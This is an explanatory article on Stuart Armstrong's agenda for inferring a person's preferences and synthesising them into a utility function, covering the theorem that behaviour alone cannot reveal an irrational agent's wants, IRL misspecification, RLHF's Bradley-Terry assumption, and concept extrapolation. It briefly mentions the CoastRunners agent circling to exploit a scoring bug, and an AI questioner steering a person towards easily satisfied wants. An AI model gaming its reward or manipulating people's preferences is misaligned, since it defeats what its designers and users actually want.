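# Synthesising human preferences into a utility function, and the later work on model splintering and concept extrapolation

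## What the research set out to do, and who did it

In 2019 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong published a plan for working out what one person wants and expressing it as a single mathematical rule that an artificial intelligence (AI) could follow. The plan belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Armstrong's later work, on what he named model splintering and concept extrapolation, took up a problem the plan had left open. People express their wishes using ideas formed in ordinary life, and those ideas may stop making sense in situations nobody has met before.

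A household example illustrates most of the problem. Suppose a software assistant that can order a household's shopping watches a woman eat a slice of cake every evening for a year, and has to decide whether to keep ordering cake. Perhaps she likes cake, or perhaps she wants to stop and her resolve fails every evening. The record of what she ate fits both explanations, and a second year of the same behaviour would too, but the assistant should keep ordering cake under the first and stop under the second. She may also want both things at once, enjoying the cake and wishing she enjoyed it less. To serve her well, the assistant would have to find out about both wishes and strike a balance she could live with.

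### The basic terms

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible state or history of the world a number, with higher numbers for those that are more preferred. For the cake eater, it might give 5 to an evening with cake, 8 to a contented evening without it, and 2 to an evening spent craving it. The absolute size of the numbers doesn't matter, because adding 100 to each of them or doubling them all doesn't change which course of action is best. The definition includes histories because some wishes are about how a state came about. An evening without cake may be worth more to her if she turned the cake down than if the shop had run out.

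A *reward function* also assigns numbers, but it has a narrower use. Designers train a learning agent to maximise it, or an observer attributes it to an agent to explain the agent's behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), it assigns a value between −1 and 1 to each pair of a situation and an action. Designers often write reward functions by hand, and the results can be poor. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a learning agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

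An agent's *policy* is a rule that determines what it does in each situation. "If it is nine o'clock and there is cake in the house, eat a slice" is part of the woman's policy, but it doesn't include her reason for eating the slice. To connect reasons with behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann add a *planner*, a map from reward functions to policies, which describes how well an agent turns what it wants into action. A strong-willed person and a weak-willed person who both want to give up cake have the same reward function in this respect but different planners, so they follow different policies.

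*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that scores well on it. An inverse reinforcement learning program that had watched a taxi driver take the long way round every toll bridge might infer that she cares more about money than about time. Copying her routes would be easier, but a copy is no use in a city she has never driven in, and it can't do better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann give these limits as reasons for wanting the reward function, and add that it is usually a much shorter description of a task than the policy.

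The usual versions of the method assume that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. If the cake eater wants to stop, her behaviour violates that assumption, because she lapses every night and always in the same direction. A program that allows only for random slips will infer that she wants cake.

The last basic term is *out of distribution*, which describes inputs that differ in kind from those used to train a system. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the interviewer reads out Armstrong's example from nature. Newly hatched turtles crawl towards light, which took them to the sea as long as the sea was brighter than the land, but fails them on a beach with artificial lighting. The household assistant would have the same problem if someone invented a drug that removed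 the craving for sugar, because nothing it had seen in the kitchen would bear directly on whether the woman would want to take the drug.

### The ambition

In the same interview, Armstrong compared his plan with other approaches to alignment. Some researchers try to keep a powerful system harmless without giving it human values. He had worked on this himself, studying systems that have little effect on the world and "oracles", which would only answer questions. Others hope to reach human values indirectly. His half-joking example was to put the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or a virtual version of him, in a room for 500 years and trust that something good comes out. His own plan was direct, which he called "doing everything the hard way in a sense". Its designers would define everything that needs defining, and the AI would then assemble the person's preferences from the data.

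Armstrong justified taking on so much by arguing that if anyone ever builds a powerful AI with the right goals, nearly all the problems on his list must have been solved along the way, "directly or indirectly". He conceded that this qualification is broad. For instance, a system that people closely supervise solves some of the problems only by leaving them to its supervisors. The argument is therefore a good reason to study the problems, but a much weaker reason to expect this particular plan to solve them. His estimates when he published the plan were consistent with this. He gave it a ten per cent chance or a little more of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods.

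### Armstrong and the Future of Humanity Institute

Armstrong trained in pure mathematics, studying at Cambridge and earning a doctorate at Oxford with a thesis in geometry. According to AI Speakers Agency's short biography, *Dr. Stuart Armstrong*, he became research director of the biotechnology company InhibOx in 2008, stayed for three years, and then spent about a decade at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

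The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group that Bostrom founded in 2005, initially for three years. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on large questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction and the prospects of advanced AI. The key papers listed on the website it left behind include Armstrong's work on a range of subjects. He wrote with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on controlling an oracle AI (2012), with Sandberg on how intelligent life might spread between galaxies (2013), and with Laurent Orseau on learning agents that people can safely interrupt (2016). The list does not include his paper with Mindermann, from which the work on preferences grew.

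The institute described its troubles as administrative. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Armstrong had left by September 2022, when the host of the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* introduced him as a former senior researcher at the institute. The research on preferences had moved with him to a company.

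### From a proof to a company

The work began in December 2017, when Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who did his part at the institute, released a proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an imperfectly rational agent wants. They presented it the following year at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They concluded that designers have to add *normative assumptions*, which define what counts as a preference or as a mistake and cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

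In June 2019 Armstrong published the plan as a research agenda, labelled version 0.9. He told the Future of Life Institute that September that the proof had led him to it. Since behaviour was not enough, he would look for preferences in the mental models people use when they judge one outcome better than another, then combine them into one utility function for the person. Readers tended to argue with him about how to combine the preferences, but he thought finding them mattered more, because that step determines what human preferences are made of.

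He also said in that interview that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only their being underdefined was really hard to deal with. For example, an elected leader might begin to rule in an authoritarian way. This is partly "tyranny", which people believe they should resist, and partly "the normal process of democracy", whose results they believe they should put up with and oppose by democratic means. Most people have never considered such a mixture, so they have no preference about it yet for even a perfect method of reading minds to find.

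That difficulty became the main focus in August 2020, when Armstrong published a long post on *model splintering*. He uses the term for what happens when moving to a new model of the world leaves old concepts, or goals that depend on them, without a single natural meaning. By then he thought the same problem lay behind most problems in AI safety. His proposed remedy is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept or goal from the narrow setting in which it was learned to a wider one. On AXRP he compared it to what physicists did with energy, a concept that changed with relativity but is still clearly continuous with the earlier one. When the concept is a value, such as fairness or a good life, he calls the process *value extrapolation*.

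On 17 February 2022, in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong (2022) announced a company in Oxford devoted to the problem. His co-founder, Rebecca Gorman, was its chief executive. She told Fortune (2023) that they met at a talk he gave on how an AI will misjudge what people want if it has only their behaviour to go on. They had collaborated on research before starting the company. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes the firm as a benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. In *We’re Aligned AI, AMA*, a public question session that opened on 1 March 2022, Armstrong stated the company's central belief that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

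In the discussion under *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, one reader who had followed Armstrong's work for years marked the announcement down because it did not say what had changed to make the problem look solvable. Armstrong replied that the problem seemed central in a way that others had not, and that he and his colleagues had already had success in generating some of the key concepts. These were reasons to work on the problem, but the reader had asked for evidence of a new method, and people had to wait for tests to get it.

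The first published benchmark came out later in 2022. It used pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". It tested whether a program would detect that its training fitted two different goals once the words and faces stopped matching. In September 2023 the company reported a high score on CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to study agents that learn the wrong goal. Jeremy Kahn (2023) covered the result for Fortune. The company's method is called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation.

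The most recent post, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 31 August 2026), proposes a new research programme or company to work on the same problem, which Armstrong now calls value generalisation. He counts the earlier results as progress, and writes that the whole case rests on a judgement call that these many difficulties are one problem and that someone can attack it directly.

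### The order of the tasks

Carrying out the whole programme for the cake eater, or for anyone else, would involve eight tasks.

1. Settle what the evidence can show. The assistant's designers need to know what a record of slices can and cannot tell them, and what they must assume in addition.
2. Find her preferences. These include ones she isn't thinking about at the moment, and the designers must also establish what in the world her ideas of "healthy" or "a treat" refer to.
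3. Combine them. Her pleasure in cake, her concern for her health and her wish to be someone who can say no all have to go into one function, each with some weight.
4. Judge the result. Nobody has a separate list of her true wants to check it against, so the designers need some other way to tell a good function from a disastrous one.
5. Notice when concepts fail. Someone may invent a food that tastes exactly like cake and has no effect on the body, and then "cake" no longer picks out one thing that she likes and regrets.
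6. Extend the concepts. The assistant has to work out what her old wishes imply about the new food, or recognise that it should ask her.
7. Test the method on problems small enough for people to know the right answer.
8. Deploy it in systems that people use.

The 2019 agenda deals mainly with the tasks from finding preferences to judging the result, and the later work mainly with noticing splintering and extending concepts. The tasks do not have to be done strictly in the order listed. In the discussion of the company's founding, Armstrong pointed out that a program can extend concepts from one model to another without any information about human psychology, or even about the existence of humans. A programmer can therefore work on extending concepts in image recognition before anyone knows how to identify a single human preference. The company's published tests used pictures and a video game,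 and did not require synthesising a person's utility function first.

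## Why behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants

The first task on that list is to settle what a record of behaviour can show. To find the limit, Armstrong and Mindermann assumed an observer that knows a person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, which is more than any real observer could know. An assistant with that knowledge could predict every slice of cake the woman will ever eat, but it still could not work out whether she wants them, because every possible set of wants is compatible with what she does.

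### Explanations as pairs

In this framework, an explanation of a person's behaviour is a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what she wants and the planner p represents how she pursues it. The pair fits her behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is her policy. This means that someone with those wants and that way of pursuing them would do exactly what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Someone could therefore claim that the woman wants only to own a racehorse, and defend the claim against any observation by saying that she is very bad at pursuing it.

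An AI that has to act for her therefore risks high *regret*, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best it could have done for her. Using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. That reward function fits her behaviour as well as any other, so the AI can't rule out that it is hers.

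Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about a person's rewards, even when they know exactly how rational she is. For example, a bonus that she gains on entering a room and loses on leaving it changes nothing she does. This kind of adjustment is called *potential shaping*, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem that no amount of data on an agent of known rationality can pin down its rewards more closely than up to such adjustments. This doubt is harmless while her surroundings stay the same, because the rival reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and an observer can reduce it by watching her in other environments. Doubt about her rationality would remain even if the observer watched her in every environment, and the reward functions it leaves open can make opposite behaviour optimal.

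### Six explanations of one slice of cake

Suppose the woman can have cake or salad each evening and always takes the cake. The table lists six explanations, with invented rewards, that fit her choices equally well.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How the planner chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake | 0.6 | 0.2 | Takes the highest reward | Cake |
| She has a weak will | 0.2 | 0.6 | Adds 0.5 to anything sweet, then takes the highest | Cake |
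| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Returns what she does, whatever the rewards | Cake |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward | Cake |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Cake |
| Weak will, signs reversed | −0.2 | −0.6 | Reverses the signs, adds 0.5 to anything sweet, then takes the highest | Cake |

People would argue about whether she likes cake or has a weak will, but nobody would propose the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. With the indifferent planner, she wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway, so an assistant would have no reason to do anything for her. The greedy planner comes with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This means she has never made a mistake, and the assistant should help her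 keep all her habits. With the anti-greedy planner, everything she does is a mistake, and the assistant should steer her away from all of it.

Any pair of a planner p and a reward function R has a sign-reversed counterpart, (−p, −R), that produces the same behaviour. The planner −p reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would, so the two reversals cancel. In the cake example, the reversed planner turns −0.2 and −0.6 back into 0.2 and 0.6, adds 0.5 to the 0.2 for sweetness, and compares 0.7 with 0.6. The reversal would also apply to the rest of her life. If the weak-will explanation assigns 0.8 to recovering from an illness, the reversed one assigns −0.8. It then explains her visits to the doctor as seeking out what she hates, so an assistant that believed it would try to keep her ill.

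### What simplicity can rule out

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference, called Occam's razor, would seem to rule out the racehorse. To define simplicity precisely, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million digits from rolling dice almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list can print them.

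The degenerate explanations are simple in this sense. Some program writes out the simplest pair that fits the woman's behaviour, and three added instructions make it output the indifferent explanation instead. The first applies the planner to the reward function, which gives her policy. The second wraps that policy in a planner that always returns it, and the third attaches a reward function that is zero everywhere. These instructions are short in any ordinary programming language. If the simplest pair took a million bits and the instructions 200, the indifferent explanation would take at most 1,000,200. Similar instructions produce the greedy and anti-greedy explanations, so all three are within a small constant of the minimum length.

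The sign-reversed explanation, by contrast, always has nearly the same complexity as the pair it reverses, because the same few instructions turn either one into the other. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to conclude that a person wants something rather than its exact opposite.

That much is proved, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended explanation, the one people would accept as reasonable, is much more complex than the simplest one. They argue for this informally, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem.

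Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour must contain detail that the degenerate explanations lack. In one experiment on anchoring bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of a person must state how strongly this bias affects her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also depend on who is judging. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable explanation contains information about the judge that is not in the policy. They add that people have searched for a simple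 theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

A serious objection to the conjecture is that human behaviour is complex too, so the complexity of the intended explanation isn't enough to support it. If the woman's brain really does something like holding wants and pursuing them imperfectly, the shortest description of her behaviour might refer to those wants. The degenerate explanations, which are built from her behaviour, would then be slightly longer than the intended one. Even a small difference could be enough to favour the intended explanation, because on the usual weighting each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, and 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. The long search doesn't prove much either, since physicists haven't found a complete theory and few of them have given up on simplicity.

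The objection weakens the argument from complexity, but it does not rule out the reversal. The theorem does not establish whether the woman's wants or their opposites have the shorter program, and an instruction to take the lowest reward is about as short as one to take the highest. The shortest description of a brain is also not guaranteed to divide into wants and competence at all. That wouldn't matter for predicting her behaviour, but it matters for an AI that is going to maximise one half of the pair.

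### Changing the language or the prior

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the intended explanation, that explanation is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and prove their result only for languages in which operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign have short programs. What counts as a reasonable language is an old open problem, but the freedom to choose one offers little help here, because designing a language to favour the intended explanation requires already knowing that explanation.

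A more promising idea is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The greedy planner is slow because, to choose among ten dishes, it checks ten times whether a dish is the one she would take, and computes her policy afresh each time. The indifferent planner computes her policy only once, so the penalty doesn't affect it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy planner can also avoid the penalty if it can read the program behind the reward function. It then detects that the program is just a wrapper around her policy, and runs the policy once.

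Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because a reward of zero is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is a single short instruction. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

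It would help to add a normative assumption about people to the prior, for instance that they usually try to get what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such an assumption to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They also point out that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to people as well, so people must share assumptions of this kind.

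### Learning the biases from examples

Designers might hope to avoid listing human biases by letting a program learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated walkers in 14-by-14 grid mazes with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. A neural network learned how each kind of walker planned, and the program then inferred the walkers' rewards from their behaviour. The researchers scored the inferred rewards by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on them.

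Because of the theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions about the walkers. They assumed that a walker plans in the same way in similar mazes. One version of the program was also trained on thousands of examples that included the rewards. The other began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted it to fit the walkers. Averaged over twelve kinds of walker, the version given the rewards scored 89.5 per cent and the other 86.4 per cent. Assuming that the walkers were rational apart from random slips gave 79.7 per cent, and assuming that they were perfect gave 67.0 per cent.

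Without the rational starting point, the score fell to 2.6 per cent. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. In new mazes it predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, against 64 per cent for the version that began near rationality. This illustrates the theorem, because the program could predict what the walkers would do while inferring almost nothing about what they wanted.

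So biases can be learned once someone has supplied a starting point, but the gain was modest. For walkers who planned perfectly, an exact planning method recovered 98 per cent of the reward and the learned networks about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues thought that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. No real people took part in these experiments. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) later took a similar approach, training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The training examples must include the correct rewards, so somebody still has to know what some of the demonstrators want.

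### Looking inside the person

The theorem concerns behaviour, and two people who behave identically may be thinking different things. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She calls in both cases, although she wants to win the hand in the first and lose it in the second.

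If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she wants to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. But an observer can infer what she wants from the code only by assuming that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and brains have no such labels.

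Steven Byrnes asked, in a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless one also had a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. Brain data can therefore rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open, but only with a further assumption about what to look for. Armstrong's 2019 plan is to look at people's mental models.

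Another commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The woman eats the cake, but might approve if the assistant stopped buying it. If her preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions designers need, but they would still have to assume that her preferences are the same in both cases.

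### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Any method of inferring rewards from behaviour has to assume a model of how people act on their wants, and that model will be wrong to some degree. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how much error the standard models tolerate. The strictest model, perfect optimality, tolerates none. The most common alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes that people are more likely to take an action the better it is, with a "temperature" setting for how random their choices are. If only the temperature is wrong, the inferred rewards still rank all policies correctly. They also identify the best policy for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes, but the cake eater does not meet this condition if she wants to stop.

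Neither model is robust to a wrong *discount rate*, the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), examines how large the resulting errors can be. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the worst-case error is at least 0.5, a distance at which the inferred rewards have almost nothing to do with the real ones.

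Potential shaping explains why. Suppose a reward function gives 990 for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty is equivalent to losing 990 now, so the two cancel, and a program that assumes this factor can add both without changing its predictions. For a person whose real factor is 0.98, the penalty is equivalent to losing only 980, so visiting the room brings a net gain of 10, which is much larger than genuine rewards of around 1. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about the effects of actions. They also show that for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can make the inferred rewards almost completely wrong.

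These are all worst cases. They show that a reward function with a huge hidden bonus could fit the data, but a program that considered only plausible rewards might never propose it. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found small biases that cause unlimited error, but identified conditions under which the error in the rewards grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Their tests on control tasks, with simulated and human data, supported this. Skalse and Abate reply that the conditions include a single best-fitting reward function, which most real cases lack, and a technical property that nobody has shown to hold in ordinary circumstances. They also object to the measure of error, which counts a reward function and its opposite as close if all their numbers are small. On present evidence, better models of people should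 usually improve the inferred rewards, but there is no general guarantee.

A known bias can even help an observer infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker avoids a dangerous hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path doesn't show her preference. An overoptimistic walker risks the hole to reach the reward she values more, so an observer who knows she is overoptimistic can tell which one that is.

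The most relevant bias for the cake eater is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, most people would wait for the larger sum, but when the thirtieth day comes, some take the $100. Similarly, someone can sincerely plan to eat salad tomorrow and then eat cake. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that such people's behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the best policy, even when the observer knows exactly what kind of irrationality is involved.

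*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour can reveal an agent's model of the world. The woman's beliefs are another unknown, since she may eat the cake because she thinks it contains no sugar. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more hopeful result for people who are slightly mistaken about their goal. If a reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour, the inferred rewards work in new settings about as well as the person would. But if the woman wants to give up cake, the reward function that best explains her evenings favours cake, so it is not close to the true one.

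### The assumption inside human comparisons

Developers of chat assistants rarely infer wants from the whole of someone's behaviour. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. This is the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it needs its own assumption about how choices relate to wants. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common basis is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B is

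P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 point raises an option's chance to about 73 per cent. Training starts with the recorded choices and searches for scores that make them likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains how direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, relies on the same formula.

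If people choose A more than half the time, the formula requires A to have the higher score. It allows for random mistakes, but not for people choosing the worse of two options more often than the better one. Applied to the woman's evenings, it would give cake the higher score, though no finite difference in scores would fit her choices exactly, because she never chooses salad. Cake may deserve the higher score, but the formula reaches that conclusion by ruling out weakness of will in advance, which is a normative assumption in the theorem's sense.

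The same thing happens when people rate answers to questions. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, a rater may prefer an answer because its length makes it look helpful, or prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident. If enough raters do this, the model learns that people want length and confidence.

The formula also measures the strength of a preference by how often people make the same choice. If 95 per cent of raters prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, and 95 per cent prefer one with a dangerous drug dose corrected, both corrected answers get the same lead in score over the uncorrected ones. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection and adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is too few to measure how often people agree. When the researchers asked people directly how much better one answer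 was, Bradley-Terry scores predicted the replies poorly.

People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can fit those choices. Raters also differ from one another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs cannot reveal what the different groups of raters want; that requires rankings of three or more answers. When developers pool the choices anyway, the resulting score reflects a particular way of combining people's views, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes. The method has still produced assistants that people find helpful, but its developers have had to judge what counts as a mistake, and their judgement leaves out most of the mistakes that people make consistently.

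### Whether language models escape the theorem

The text used to train language models contains many accounts of people who do things they wish they didn't. A current model told about the cake eater will suggest finding out whether she is trying to stop, although nobody gave it a list of biases. This can make the theorem seem irrelevant now.

Armstrong considered a version of this argument in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. In his optimistic scenario, designers label a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The labels then let a program use psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction to learn what people want. Without labels or something like them, he argued, the theorem applies to the text too, because writing is also behaviour. One of the simplest explanations of a library is that its authors were always rational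 and wrote whatever served their purposes, as a dishonest politician does. A program could predict every sentence in the library without taking any of them as true.

In his pessimistic scenario, the labels do not enable a program to interpret the text. He argues that the anchoring bias is formally closer to a taste in food than to hindsight bias or racial bias. A program could therefore sort all the labelled examples correctly and go wrong as soon as it moved on to new ones. Greater intelligence would not help if the categories have no clear boundaries, just as it would not help a program classify pictures if the labels it learned from were wrong.

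For everyday cases, current models look much more like the optimistic scenario. A model that predicts human writing well has to predict what people say about each other's wants and mistakes, because so much writing is about them. Its developers can then train or instruct it to rely on those judgements when it helps someone. The theorem still holds for language models, and relying on these judgements is still a normative assumption, because it treats what people say about wants as broadly correct. But this assumption is far easier to state than a list of every human bias.

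The model learns people's disagreements along with their judgements. If Americans and Indians explain the same act differently, its answer will depend on whose writing it learned from, and then on whose comparisons its developers used to train it further. If a woman drinks two glasses of wine every evening, some writers will call it a pleasure and others a problem. Where writers are evenly split, training the model on more of their writing will not settle what she wants, and its answer may depend on which raters the developers happened to hire.

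## Finding partial preferences and fixing what they refer to

To get around the theorem, Armstrong starts with what someone thinks when she judges one thing better than another. Suppose the cake eater is walking home late, sees an unlit alley and thinks she doesn't want to go down it in case someone mugs her. For a moment she has in mind a small picture of the world, containing the alley, herself and a possible mugger, and she judges one version of it worse than another. Armstrong calls the picture a *partial model* and the judgement a *partial preference*. The 2019 agenda builds everything else from such judgements.

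A partial preference compares two situations along one dimension and holds the rest fixed. Wishing to be rich rather than poor is another of Armstrong's examples. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he described someone going to a film who would like a friend to come. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend's presence or absence, and almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting it. The preference is genuine, but it isn't a general rule about what she wants.

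### Three attempts at a definition

In *Partial preferences and models* (2019), Armstrong describes every possible world by a long list of numbers. He divides the list into foreground variables Y, which the person is thinking about, and background variables Z, which she isn't. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that

for every z in Z, the world y⁺ + z is better than the world y⁻ + z.

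The plus sign here means "combined with". For the wish to be rich, y⁺ is being rich, y⁻ is being poor, and z is everything else.

Armstrong gives the example of deciding whether to walk or run home. Sweden's national income, the number of deaths from malaria and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe are in the background. They are irrelevant only while they stay within a reasonable range, since he would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on his head. The background therefore includes a person's expectations about what the world is normally like, most of which she has never put into words.

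This definition was too narrow. It allows only two foreground values, so it can't express the view that the more people smile, the better the world is. In July 2019, *Toy model piece #1* replaced it with a *preorder*, a ranking that can leave many pairs of worlds uncompared. If w(n, v) is a world with n smiling people and v stands for everything else about it, then

w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) exactly when v = v′ and n ≤ m.

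Three smiles are better than two if nothing else differs, and the preference doesn't rank worlds that differ in other ways.

Preorders turned out to be too permissive. They allow cycles, as when someone thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise round the coast, and Armstrong needed an elaborate calculation to turn preorders into numbers. A reader found another problem, which is that the calculation centres each separate ranking on zero. If someone wants more social connection in worlds where everyone has enough to eat, and a better safety net in worlds of extreme poverty, the calculation gives the comfortable worlds and the poor ones the same average score.

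The third definition, in *Toy model piece #4* (September 2019), is a one-to-one map that pairs each world with a worse one. For someone who prefers a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, the map replaces the ice cream with the kick. For someone who thinks a larger population is better, it removes one person, and applying it repeatedly produces a chain of worlds, each worse than the last. A reader asked how a one-to-one map could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches. Armstrong split such a preference into two.

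The third version also doesn't need the same foreground and background to work everywhere. The number of people might reach thousands in an idyllic village and trillions on a crowded Earth, but a village of trillions makes no sense, so nobody can vary the number freely while keeping "village" fixed. Armstrong expected the definition to change again, because the right one depends on how people actually model things. The first version is enough for most of what follows.

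### Why mental models

The theorem covers only what a person does, whereas partial models are part of how she thinks. Treating the judgements in these models as her preferences is still a normative assumption. Armstrong presents it as a choice that facts about brains do not require designers to make.

In the interview, he defended this choice over relying on what people say or do, since they may lie about what they want or act by mistake. But people who lie generally know it, because what they say differs from what they are modelling internally. The cake eater might tell her doctor that she doesn't care for sweet things, buy a cake on the way home, and think as she pays that she would rather be someone who had walked past. Armstrong's plan is to treat that thought as evidence of what she wants, alongside whatever she thinks while eating.

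One reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences*, another of Armstrong's posts, doubted that anything in the mind is a preference. On this view, the word only describes a pattern in what people do. A follower of Freud might also divide the mind differently and arrive at a different list of wants. Neither point refutes Armstrong's assumption, since he offers it as a choice. But his plan requires brains to contain something close enough to his description for an AI to find, and whether they do is an empirical question.

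### Asking without changing the answer

A person thinks about very few of her preferences at any given moment. While writing *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong was thinking about how to explain his ideas, not about his political beliefs or taste in music, though he could have answered questions about either. Watching someone for a week would reveal more of her partial models, but still far too few.

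The agenda therefore includes judgements that she would make if something prompted her. A *one-step hypothetical* is a short prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background, that leads her to form a model and make a judgement within it. She doesn't need to reply. Her basic preferences are all the judgements she would make in response to an enormous number of these prompts, each considered as if it were the first to reach her in the period under study. Nobody could carry this out, so the AI has to estimate what her judgements would be.

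These restrictions exist because questions can change people. If someone asks the cake eater whether she would mind the bakery closing, she will probably report a view she already holds. After half an hour of questions about diabetes and self-respect, she may report a view that the conversation created, and a different interviewer could have led her to the opposite one. The risk is greater if the questioner is an AI already trying to maximise the function it is estimating, because it would gain by steering her towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong believed that designers could remove this incentive, and told the Future of Life Institute that his paper on the subject might come out soon.

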